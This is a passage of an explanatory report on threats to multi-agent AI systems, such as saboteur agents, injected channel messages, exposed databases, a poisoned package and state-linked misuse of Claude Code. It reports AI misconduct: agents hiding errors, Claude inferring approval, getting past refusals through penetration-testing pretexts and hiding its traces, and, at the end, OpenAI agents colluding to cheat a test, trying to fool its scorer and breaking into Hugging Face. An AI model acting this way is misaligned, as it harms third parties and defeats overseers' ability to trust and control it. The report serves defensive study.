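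Huang and colleagues planted the errors in two ways, and the contrast between them is more informative about intent. In one, a program altered a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of the agent's messages, so the amount of error stayed roughly constant. In the other, they rewrote the agent's instructions to make it introduce errors and hide them itself.

| How the errors arose | Loss in GPT-3.5 teams | Loss in GPT-4o teams |
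|---|---|---|
| A program altered the agent's messages | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| The agent had instructions to hide errors in its work | 11.4% | 18.2% |

Switching from GPT-3.5 to the stronger GPT-4o barely changed the loss from altered messages but increased the loss from hidden sabotage by more than half. The researchers explain that GPT-3.5 often lost track of its hostile instructions, while GPT-4o followed them better. A better model usually makes fewer mistakes, so an upgrade can reduce accidental harm while making deliberate harm worse. Because these models are old and the altered messages only roughly imitate mistakes, the comparison is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

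Some of the planted errors improved the result. In one debating team based on GPT-3.5, they raised the score for judging texts by up to 12.1%. An obvious error can prompt other agents to re-examine work they would otherwise have accepted, so a malicious agent would try to avoid making one.

The researchers also tried letting each agent challenge the others and adding an inspector that corrects messages. In the two most vulnerable designs, the combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. However, the planted errors were not aimed at the inspector, and a saboteur who knew about it could try to deceive it too.

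### Permission limits and the case against asking about intent

Podala Narasimha argues that every control must hold whatever the agent intends, which is an objection to all this effort to separate error from malice. Such controls also avoid a practical problem. The other agents see only a wrong answer, and Lee, Yun and colleagues assume that those agents cannot tell a mistake from a lie.

Much of the research on agent permissions takes this view. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users decide what an agent may do. Its table lists ten in which the adversary is an agent that is not malicious but may hallucinate or obey planted text. That description covers both faulty and compromised agents, and the systems need no separate defence for each. Six of the 21 systems have no stated threat model.

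The objection is right about limits that a fixed program enforces. Michael and Roesner found that more than half of the systems use fixed rules or ask the user to decide. Others let a language model judge whether an action complies with the user's policy. The cause matters again there, because the model may catch an honest mistake, but an attacker can write text designed to persuade it. In the commercial Claude chatbot, the researchers saw an e-mail draft go through without a prompt although the setting was "Needs approval". When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A user might welcome that shortcut in ordinary work, but it is risky if planted text can influence what the model infers.

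Asking the user for permission every time also has limits, because people who receive too many requests tend to grant more than they should. A hostile agent can exploit this by waiting until the user is busy and hiding a harmful request among routine ones, whereas a faulty agent asks when its task requires it.

Michael and Roesner also criticise how little the threat models vary. All but one of the systems they review assume that the agent and its provider are benign, and they want future designs to consider malicious users and providers as well. A limit that works whatever the agent's intent can still depend heavily on the good intentions of whoever sets or enforces it.

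Even a perfectly enforced limit can be set too high. Suppose the payer sends 20 transfers a day, averaging €2,000, and the bank caps the daily total at €40,000. If the payer is faulty and misdirects one transfer in 500, the average loss is €80 a day before the firm recovers anything. Under the same cap, a hostile payer with access to a crooked supplier's account could steal the full €40,000 on the first day. A firm that expected only mistakes would see little reason to lower the cap.

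### The defences that depend on intent

The firm's other defences have to deal with the harm that limits still allow, and they can hardly do so without distinguishing mistakes from attacks.

Redundancy is the clearest case. The firm needs different models to protect it against shared mistakes, and different vendors to protect it against a corrupt vendor. It should also find out which model each vendor uses, because two products with different names may run on the same one.

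Testing can estimate how often a checker makes mistakes. If it handles 300 typical invoices without an error, the firm can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar invoices is below 1%. This assumes that the test invoices are a fair sample of future work and that the checker will treat future invoices the same way. Both assumptions are plausible for a faulty checker that nobody has altered since the test. But a malicious checker may behave correctly until it sees an invoice from one particular supplier, and 300 clean results provide almost no evidence against that.

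Judging checkers by their error counts can expel honest ones and miss malicious ones. If the firm expelled each of the seven checkers at its first wrong vote, an honest checker with a 20% error rate would have an 89% chance of expulsion within ten invoices. If the firm instead ranked them by error rate, a malicious checker that lied only about one supplier could rank as the most accurate. Counting errors can find the least accurate checker, but to find a dishonest one the firm should ask who gains from the errors. Random mistakes will sometimes favour the firm and sometimes a supplier, whereas a bought checker's errors should keep benefiting the same party. A fault can also produce a one-sided pattern, for example if a checker always misreads one supplier's unusual invoice layout, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but does not prove guilt.

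The same difficulty appears in Laws and colleagues' study, where the auditor found more culprits when its instructions described an attacker's aims than when they asked about a mistake. An owner who treats every failure as a mistake will tend to look for mistakes and may miss a malicious agent.

The firm can begin recovery before anyone knows the cause by suspending the suspect checker, keeping its records and sending its invoices to the finance officer. These steps make sense whether the checker is faulty, compromised or malicious. The next decision requires a judgement about intent. A faulty checker can return after a correction and a new test, and the firm can limit its review to the kind of invoice that caused trouble, but neither measure is safe with a malicious checker.

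If the evidence remains unclear, the firm can compare the consequences of each mistake. Keeping an honest checker suspended for another week means more work for the officer. Reinstating a malicious one gives its owner another chance to steal, this time knowing what the firm looked for.

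## The infrastructure adversary: control of the channels, stores and machines that agents share

A panel of honest checkers protects a firm only if their votes reach the payer unaltered. An infrastructure adversary controls what the agents share, so it can alter or block those votes even while every agent works as its owner intended. In early 2026, Moltbook, the social network for agents, left its shared database open to anyone who looked for it.

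### The exposed Moltbook database

Agents on Moltbook post, comment, vote and send one another private messages. The site stored all of this in a database at Supabase, a hosting service. *Hacking Moltbook*, by cloud-security researchers at Wiz, reports that the site's web pages contained a database key that any visitor could read. This is normal at Supabase, and the key is harmless if the site's owner has set rules about who may see or change each row. Moltbook had no such rules, and Fortune (2026) reported that even people who had not logged in could read and change its core data.

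The researchers could read every registered agent's access token, about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Anyone who had an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. In some of the conversations, agents had shared keys for other services, including OpenAI's, so the exposure also put accounts outside Moltbook at risk.

A stranger could also edit agents' existing posts, as Wiz showed by changing the text of a live one. Because agents read posts as input, an attacker could have added hidden instructions to a popular post and reached thousands of agents at once. The instructions would have appeared under the name of an agent that others might trust.

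The researchers contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January 2026. Within two hours, a first fix protected the tokens and the owners' e-mail addresses, but posts could still be changed, and the researchers altered their test post after that fix. Moltbook needed three more rounds of repairs, the last just over three hours after the first contact.

Wiz reports no abuse by others but does not rule it out, and it questions the integrity of all posts, votes and ratings from that period. 404 Media reported that the flaw let anyone take control of the site's agents. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, so an attacker could have found it too.

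Even if every agent on Moltbook had been honest, reliable and immune to prompt injection, a stranger could still have posted in any agent's name. The agent's owner would have found nothing wrong with it, and other agents would have believed that it wrote the post.

### What cryptography takes from an attacker on the channel

Security engineers often assume that the attacker carries every message between the parties. This attacker can read, block, alter and replay messages, and send new ones under any name, but cannot break cryptography. Without the right key, it cannot read an encrypted message or produce a valid signature. This is called the Dolev-Yao model, after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who published it in the early 1980s. The model is deliberately pessimistic, because a system that withstands such an attacker does not have to trust its network.

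| The attacker's power | What takes it away | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | Encryption | Seeing who writes to whom, when and at what length |
| Altering or inventing messages | Signatures | Spoiling a message so that the receiver rejects it |
| Replaying old messages | A running number inside the signed message | Nothing, if the receiver remembers which numbers it has accepted |
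| Blocking or delaying messages | Nothing | All of it, though a gap in the numbers can reveal a missing message |

Signatures also depend on the receiver having the sender's genuine public key, which is used to check them. An attacker who controls how public keys are delivered can substitute their own and then sign messages that the receiver will accept as the sender's.

Signatures would have helped on Moltbook if each owner had kept the agent's signing key off the platform. The database would then have contained nothing that let an attacker sign as the agent. But an attacker with write access could still have replaced the public keys stored there, so readers would have needed to get those keys from somewhere else.

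### Altering the messages to one honest agent

Without these protections, an attacker may need access to only one agent's incoming messages to mislead a whole team. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on teams of three to six agents running on GPT-4o. The attacker knew the team's task but not its models or structure, and could not alter any agent. A separate language model read the intercepted messages and wrote instructions suited to the targeted agent's role. It then judged how well the instructions had worked and revised them for the next message.

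The researchers tried to make the teams refuse every request or do something specific. The specific aim was to change the answer to multiple-choice questions and, in programming tasks, to add an unwanted function that scans the names of the user's files. The table gives success rates for teams built with AutoGen.

| Attacker's aim | Agents in a chain | Agents in a tree | All agents connected | Random connections |
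|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change answers in biology | 93% | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| Add the unwanted function | 95% | 90% | 96% | 83% |
| Make the team refuse biology questions | 96% | 94% | 95% | 89% |

The chain was the structure most vulnerable to attacks that changed answers, because each agent heard only from the one before it. In the other structures, agents that had not received the attacker's text could object to a wrong answer. They had less reason to object to an extra function in a program that still did its job. The attacker's success also depended on the victim's position. When all the agents were connected, the attacker changed 44% of biology answers through the second speaker and 95% through the third, who spoke last.

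He and colleagues also attacked two software-writing systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45% to 69% when the victim was the programmer or the chief technology officer, but never when it was the chief executive or the chief product officer. The researchers attribute these failures to ChatDev's rules, which set a goal and a required output for each phase. A narrow message format can therefore limit an attacker who has already reached the channel.

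The study did not test encryption or signatures, so its results show what an attacker can do on an unprotected channel but not how hard it is to reach one. The attacker in the study had to persuade the victim, and more authoritative wording raised the success rate for changing answers in the tree from 20% to 41%. Someone who controls the whole channel can rewrite the victim's messages to the other agents without persuading it, so the results understate the danger.

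### When the attacker has a valid key

Signatures do not help against an attacker who holds a valid key. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) matches increasingly capable attackers with the defences each one can defeat. In its simulation, three drones collect data from 20 ground sensors. A language model decides which sensors the drones visit next, based on reports of each sensor's waiting data, battery energy and signal loss. The attacker falsifies these reports so that the model neglects the sensors that most need a visit. Without any defence, the attack raised the number of lost data packets to 3.1 times the normal level.

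The first attacker intercepts reports on their way to the model but has no key, which makes it close to the Dolev-Yao attacker. The defence uses a secret key to calculate a tag from each report's content, the time and a sequence number, and adds the tag to the report. The attacker cannot make a valid tag for an altered report or reuse an old tag, so the system rejected every altered report.

The second attacker controls the component that writes the reports, so it can give false reports valid tags. This defeats the first defence, and losses were again about three times the normal level. The system therefore has to compare the reports with information the attacker does not control. It can predict signal loss from the positions of the drones and sensors, and battery energy from the record of past visits. These comparisons exposed the attacker in every round.

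The third attacker knows about both comparisons and falsifies only the amount of waiting data, which neither comparison checks. But each report must still be consistent with earlier ones. Suppose a sensor holds 40 packets and the attacker reports 60. A drone then collects 24, and at most four new packets arrive, so the sensor actually holds between 16 and 20. If the attacker again exaggerates by 50%, the next report will be between 24 and 30. A sensor that had held 60 packets would still hold at least 36, so at least one of the two reports must be false.

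To avoid detection, the third attacker had to exaggerate so little that the attack did no measurable damage. However, Homaei and colleagues programmed the attacker to stay within the limits they had calculated, so, as they acknowledge, the result confirms those limits but does not test them independently. The defence also requires the operator to know how many new packets can arrive in one round, which may be difficult outside a simulation.

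Detecting the first two attackers made the losses worse, because the system replaced each rejected report with the last one it had accepted, which grew more and more outdated. The attackers no longer controlled where the drones went, but losses rose to more than five times normal. When the system switched to a simple scheduler that ignored current reports, losses fell to 2.2 times normal. A team that rejects false messages therefore needs another way to work while the attack continues.

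### The owner of the machine

Many agents run on rented computers, and a hostile owner of such a computer may not need to attack the channel. An agent has to decrypt a message before using it, and it needs its signing key in memory to sign a reply. On ordinary hardware, the machine's owner can read both the decrypted message and the key.

Confidential computing prevents this by running the agent in a protected part of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, this environment can hide prompts, passwords, conversation history and the model itself from the operating system and from the software that divides the machine among customers. Some Nvidia chips extend the protection to the graphics processors that run large models. Computing directly on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it is 100 to 10,000 times slower.

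Before sending any secrets, the agent's owner also needs to check that the program is running in such an environment. The hardware can provide a signed statement that identifies the program and the machine's security settings, which the owner then verifies. This process is called remote attestation.

This protection does not stop the machine's owner from shutting the program down, limiting its computing power or trying to restart it from an old saved state. The timing of the program's work may also leak some information. Once the agent sends data to an outside service, the hardware no longer protects that data.

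Protected hardware does not stop an agent from obeying injected text, because attestation checks which program is running, not whether the text it reads is trustworthy. When agents delegate a task in a chain, attestation can confirm the program at every step, but not that the last agent's task is still what the user asked for.

### A poisoned software package

An attacker can also reach agents through the software developers use to build them. LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs one interface to language models from many companies. Trend Micro points out that everything from simple scripts to advanced coding agents depends on it. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions containing malware on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to an outside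 server.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software before release. A compromised version of Trivy exposed the token that let LiteLLM publish on PyPI. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to the compromise of Trivy on 19 March. Three days after the attack on LiteLLM, the attackers poisoned another package, telnyx.

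Accounts differ on how long the compromised versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but the security company Integrity360 reports that PyPI did not block the downloads until 13:38, almost three hours after the first version appeared. The two timelines are incompatible, because Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) counts more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. The number of victims may differ, because one organisation can download a package many times.

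The malware was discovered because a bug made it start copies of itself until it crashed a researcher's computer. Trend Micro believes that the theft would otherwise have gone unnoticed. According to Integrity360, the attackers then interfered with the investigation by flooding the public discussion with spam and closing it from stolen maintainer accounts.

The malware stole credentials, but an attacker in the same position could also alter the prompts and replies that pass through the library. Protected hardware may not help, because if a company approves an agent built with a poisoned package, attestation will confirm that the approved program is running. Specifying the exact version of each package offers better protection against a sudden malicious release. LiteLLM says its official Docker image, a ready-made installation, escaped the attack because it used fixed package versions.

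### The message queue in the invoice system

A thief who controls the invoice system's message queue can forge an invoice record for a crooked supplier on the approved list, and then a "match" under the checker's name. The payer then sends the money, although neither the reader nor the checker has seen the invoice.

Replacing the checker with seven models from seven vendors would not help, because the thief can forge seven votes as easily as one. The voting thresholds in the previous section would not help either, because they only limit how many members can be dishonest, and every member here is honest. The thief can also show different readers different messages, so the payer might see seven votes for an invoice while the finance officer, who reads the same queue, sees no invoice.

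The queue is also the firm's audit trail, so the thief can rewrite the evidence. The thief could make it show the checker approving a series of bad invoices, and the firm might then suspend an honest agent and keep using the compromised queue. Comparing the payer's receipts with the bank statement can catch mistakes, but it may not catch the thief, who can alter the receipts to match as they pass through the queue. The officer should compare the bank statement with the original invoices in the mailbox, because neither passes through the queue.

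Signatures would prevent most of these forgeries. The reader can sign each record together with a running number and a fingerprint of the original invoice (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). The checker can sign its verdict together with a fingerprint of the record it checked. Without this fingerprint, the thief could take a genuine "match" for one invoice and attach it to another. The payer must check both signatures with public keys that the officer installed directly, because the thief could replace any keys delivered through the queue.

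The thief could still block messages and delay payments. A missing number would alert the payer but would not show whether an attack or a fault caused it. Meanwhile, the officer can pay urgent invoices by hand from the originals. The payer should never respond to a failure by accepting unsigned messages, since the thief could have caused the failure.

The audit trail needs protection against deletion as well as forgery. Homaei and colleagues link log entries with fingerprints, as Laws and colleagues do with messages, to stop a compromised component from erasing evidence against itself. But a thief who controls the entire log can change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. The officer should therefore save the latest fingerprint every evening in a place the queue cannot reach. The firm's backup should also receive messages directly from the agents, because a copy taken from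 the queue would include whatever the thief had written there.

All of this depends on the keys staying secret. If the three agents run on one rented machine or use the same poisoned package, a single break-in could expose every signing key and the bank credential too. The attacker could then bypass the queue and order transfers directly, up to the bank's limits. Running the payer on a separate machine, with as little shared software as possible, would make this harder.

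The firm also needs a check that still works if the thief can sign messages. It could compare the total paid to each supplier with the value of the goods the warehouse has received from that supplier, provided the agents cannot change the warehouse's records. A thief who knew about this check would have to keep payments within the value of the goods received, and could then gain little more than early payment for a supplier.

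After expelling the thief, the firm has to replace the keys and review everything the queue carried during the break-in. It may not know when the break-in began, because the thief could have altered the entries that would show the date. The fingerprints the officer saved can identify records that haven't changed since then, but those records could have been false from the start. The firm therefore has to rebuild its accounts from the original invoices, warehouse records and bank statements.

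## The human-operator adversary: an espionage campaign run through AI agents

A person with authority over AI agents can give them orders directly, while an attacker who controls the agents' message queue has to forge orders. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that customers of its programming agent, Claude Code, were directing groups of agents to break into other organisations' computers and steal data.

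### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins, but CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported at least 30.

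The operators chose the targets and built a framework in which Claude acted as the orchestrator, splitting each attack into small tasks for other Claude agents. The agents looked for weaknesses, exploited them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement under the same title, it estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack.

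Those decisions included whether to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Many companies rely on human approval as a safeguard, but it did not protect the victims here because the approvers were the attackers.

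Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Such firms break into clients' systems with permission, so the requests were not obviously criminal. Splitting the work also helped the operators, because each task looked harmless by itself and the agent that received it did not know what the other agents were doing.

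The agents often exaggerated their findings and sometimes invented data. Some of the credentials they reported did not work, and some "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators therefore had to check the results, which made the campaign less efficient.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans cut the operators off from Claude but could not undo the break-ins, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to the victims' systems.

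### Doubts about the evidence

Outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses) that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised this omission and pointed out that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques in the report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* notes that the security firm Volexity had published such traces a month earlier, in a report on a suspected China-linked group that used language models.

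Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Sharing them may have helped those organisations protect themselves, but it did not let the public check the report.

Critics also questioned how much the agents had done on their own. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked which tasks AI had actually sped up and how often people had to intervene. Klein acknowledged that people had built the framework and called that the hardest part. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had claimed "thousands of requests per second" when the rate was often several per second.

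In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, the security specialist Dan Tentler doubted that attackers could get models to comply when other people could not. But Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% is the share of the campaign's work that Claude did, and the company gives no figure for how often Claude refused.

As evidence of Chinese involvement, Klein cited similarities to earlier state-sponsored groups and a choice of targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not reveal everything. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco,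 found it odd that such a group would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested the group might have wanted to be noticed.

Working hours and targets are easy to imitate, so the public evidence for state sponsorship is weaker than Anthropic's "high confidence" suggests. These doubts matter less for classifying the adversary, because whoever the operators were, they controlled the agents and told them to break in.

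### A break-in with a recovered record

A campaign in Mexico left better evidence because investigators recovered the attacker's files. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), a single operator broke into nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The breach affected tax and vehicle records, patient files and electoral systems. The operator wrote 1,088 prompts, and Claude Code executed 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and the operator used the results to give Claude new tasks.

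*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, also identifies Claude as the main technical executor. Dragos assisted the investigation and examined an intrusion at a city water utility, where the attacker got into the office network and then tried to reach the systems that control physical equipment.

Claude at first recognised the requests as attacks and refused them. The operator then added notes on penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test a system's defences) to the project's standing instructions. Each new session loaded these instructions automatically, so the operator did not need to persuade Claude again. Claude also took some steps to hide its traces without being specifically asked. These steps still served the operator's purpose, unlike the actions of an agent that works against its operator.

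The Mexican record shows that attackers can run a campaign like GTG-1002 largely through agents, though it does not confirm the details of GTG-1002 itself.

### Why authentic instructions are no protection

In both campaigns, the attacker was the agent's principal. Some press reports called Claude hijacked in the GTG-1002 campaign, but a hijacked agent serves an outsider instead of its principal. Anthropic writes that the operators "manipulated" Claude. Their false story about security testing misled the model about the purpose of its work but did not change whose orders it followed.

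The agents made mistakes, such as inventing passwords, but those mistakes did not cause the harm. Fixing them would have made matters worse, because the agents would have been more useful to the thieves.

Checking whether instructions are authentic does not help either, because the operator's instructions are authentic. A signature would confirm that they came from the account holder, and a record of origin would trace them to the operator rather than to a hostile web page. The defender has to judge whether the instructions themselves are acceptable.

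That is difficult because an honest security tester may ask for the same things. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on biological misuse, concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields with both good and bad uses. It proposes limiting the most sensitive capabilities to users whose legitimacy the company has verified. For penetration testing, a provider could similarly ask for proof that the target has agreed to the test.

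The operators had legitimate authority over the agents only in a narrow sense. The agents had no other owner whose orders they should have followed, and Anthropic does not report that the accounts were stolen, but its rules prohibited what the operators did.

### Deployers, users and approvers

Deployers, users and approvers have different opportunities to misuse an agent.

| Position | What a hostile person can do | Who is best placed to stop them |
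|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Set harmful goals, supply the tools and write system instructions that hide the purpose | The model provider |
| User | Request harmful work through the interface, within the limits the deployer has set | The deployer, and sometimes the model provider |
| Approver or administrator | Let a harmful action through or switch off a control | A second approver whom the first cannot overrule |

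The GTG-1002 operators appear to have held all these roles themselves. Nobody inside the operation had a reason to object, so only the model provider could stop the agents directly.

A provider can see patterns that are invisible in a single conversation. In April 2026, Anthropic found a China-based studio that had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. In its system instructions, the studio told Claude never to reveal that the personas were automated. The text Claude received in each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, while the customer seemed to have a real match. The fraud became clear only from the wider operation, including the payments and the fake activity around the conversations.

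A provider can cut off access only to its own service. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it. In another case, an operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban.

A hostile user usually has less power than a deployer because the deployer decides which tools and data the agent can use. The deployer may also know things that the provider doesn't. For example, an employer can tell whether a clerk who asks an agent for 500 customer files works with those customers.

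An administrator who switches off a control lets through every later action that the control covered, while an approver can let through only the actions that reach them. At the operator's request, for example, one component of the Malian system stopped requiring a warrant before it produced an intelligence file on a phone number, so later users had no warrant check to bypass.

The traditional protection is separation of duties, which means no one person can carry out every step of a sensitive action. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies a related principle to agents. For example, an agent that has read confidential material may lose the right to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session. Tallam's design also gives each agent in a delegation chain less authority than whoever delegated the task to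 it. This limits the agents but not the person at the start of the chain, so the company still has to divide that person's powers.

### Deceived approvers and stolen accounts

An honest person can also approve a harmful action. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a service that helps criminals trick finance staff into sending them money. The service uses language models to search stolen e-mails for account numbers, payment deadlines and reporting lines, and then draft convincing payment requests. It can also put a fake "urgent review meeting" in an employee's calendar shortly before the request arrives.

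An employee who falls for this is trying to do the job properly. Dismissing them would help little, because a replacement would receive equally convincing messages. The employee needs a source of information that the thief does not control, such as a phone number already on file.

Overloaded approvers can miss errors even when nobody lies to them. The GTG-1002 operators sometimes reviewed hours of agents' work in a few minutes. They could tolerate missing an error, since the result might be only a failed break-in. A company that expects its own staff to review agents at that pace should not treat the approval as a strong safeguard. It can ask for fewer approvals and allow more time for those that matter.

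Anyone who steals an operator's account gains the operator's powers. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The activist mixed the hostile requests with the owners' normal traffic, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers.

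The remedy in such a case is to cancel the stolen key and give its owner a new one. Banning the owner would punish a victim, and the thief could switch to another stolen key.

### Attribution when one person directs many agents

Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide to who is behind an operation, though investigators have traditionally treated a large and technically varied campaign as a sign of a well-funded team. The activist with the stolen keys, apparently working alone, tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14. By the same reasoning, the scale and coordination that Anthropic emphasised in its report on GTG-1002 are weak evidence of state sponsorship.

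The hours at which agents act are also weak evidence of where their operator lives if the agents work unattended. One group of Chinese-speaking operators had agents that kept collecting information while the operators were away. The times of the operator's own prompts and approvals are more useful, but the model provider may have those while the victim sees only the agents' activity.

Even a full set of prompts may not identify the person who wrote them. Investigators learned from the Mexican record what the operator wanted and how the agents carried it out, but Dragos still describes the adversary as unknown.

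The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Check Point Research found that all the operations it documented were discovered through the attackers' carelessness or a model provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' own controls. A careful operator who runs a model privately is less likely to appear in such reports.

A company can make attribution easier within its own systems by recording which person started each task and who approved each step. Tallam proposes recording the whole chain of delegation, from the person through each agent to the final action. But if a thief has used someone's account, even a perfect record will lead to the account's owner.

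### The finance officer in the invoice system

The protections added to the invoice system have given the finance officer a lot of power. The officer signs transfers above €10,000, maintains the list of approved bank accounts, can cancel payments during the overnight hold, and compares the bank statement with the original invoices. A dishonest officer could misuse all these powers together.

Suppose the firm owes a supplier €30,000 for a genuine order. The officer adds an accomplice's account to the approved list as the supplier's new account, then e-mails the reader a false invoice with that account number. The reader copies the invoice correctly, the checker finds the matching order, and the payer submits the transfer. The officer signs it and lets the overnight hold expire.

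All the agents have worked properly and every signature is genuine. Seven checkers would approve the invoice as readily as one. When the supplier's real invoice arrives, the checker rejects it as already paid. The officer can report that the bank statement agrees with the invoices, so the firm may learn of the theft only when the supplier complains. The model provider is also unlikely to notice, because the agents have only processed an invoice.

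The firm should therefore divide the officer's duties. A purchasing manager could maintain the list of supplier accounts and, before changing one, call the supplier at the number in the original contract. The officer could still sign payments but not choose where they go. An outside accountant could compare the bank statement with the invoices.

The bank should enforce this division, because anyone who can edit the agents' instructions could remove a rule that exists only there. Changes to those instructions should also need a second person's approval. Otherwise, an administrator could tell the checker to approve every invoice from one supplier, with the same result as buying a checker from a dishonest vendor.

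Emergency payments made by hand should also require a second signature. If the officer can pay invoices alone whenever the queue fails, a dishonest officer has a reason to make it fail.

These measures do not stop two employees who steal together. A second approver adds little if both people rely on the same forged document, or if each assumes the other has checked it. The purchasing manager's phone call helps because it brings in information from outside the queue and the mailbox.

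If the firm discovers a fraudulent payment, the officer's signature alone does not reveal what went wrong.

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is dishonest | Links to the recipient, or account changes with no business reason | Withdraw the officer's powers and review past approvals |
| Someone deceived the officer | A false message or document that explains the decision | Warn other staff and confirm account changes by telephone |
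| The officer was overloaded | Many approvals within a short time | Send the officer fewer cases and allow more time for each |
| A thief used the officer's account | An unfamiliar device, or approvals while the officer was away | Cancel the thief's access, replace the signing key and review what the thief approved |

The strictest voting rule for the seven checkers would send the officer so many genuine invoices that overload would be much more likely. It could also give a dishonest officer a plausible excuse.

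The evidence of deception needs similar caution, because a dishonest officer could send the false message themselves. The firm should give the officer's signing rights to someone else while it investigates, without assuming that the officer is guilty. It should also issue the replacement a new key, in case a thief still has the old one.

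## When an agent's own aims do the harm: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

The operators of the GTG-1002 campaign told their agents to break into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to, while looking for a way to cheat on a test they were taking.

### A test that some agents could not pass

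The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions allowed agents to get the flag only by using that flaw. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full ability.

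Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not lead to the flag. The test's designers had not intended this and estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

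On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task asked for help by leaving a note on an internal service that supplies software packages. Other agents found the note and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

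Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking their targets. They held back from submitting them because they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI had not set one up. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

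### How the cheating led to Hugging Face

The agents targeted Hugging Face because records stored there might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on 11 July the agents got into the company's production systems. About 700 agents took part. They ran commands on 41 of the machines or processes that handle datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to tests of this kind.

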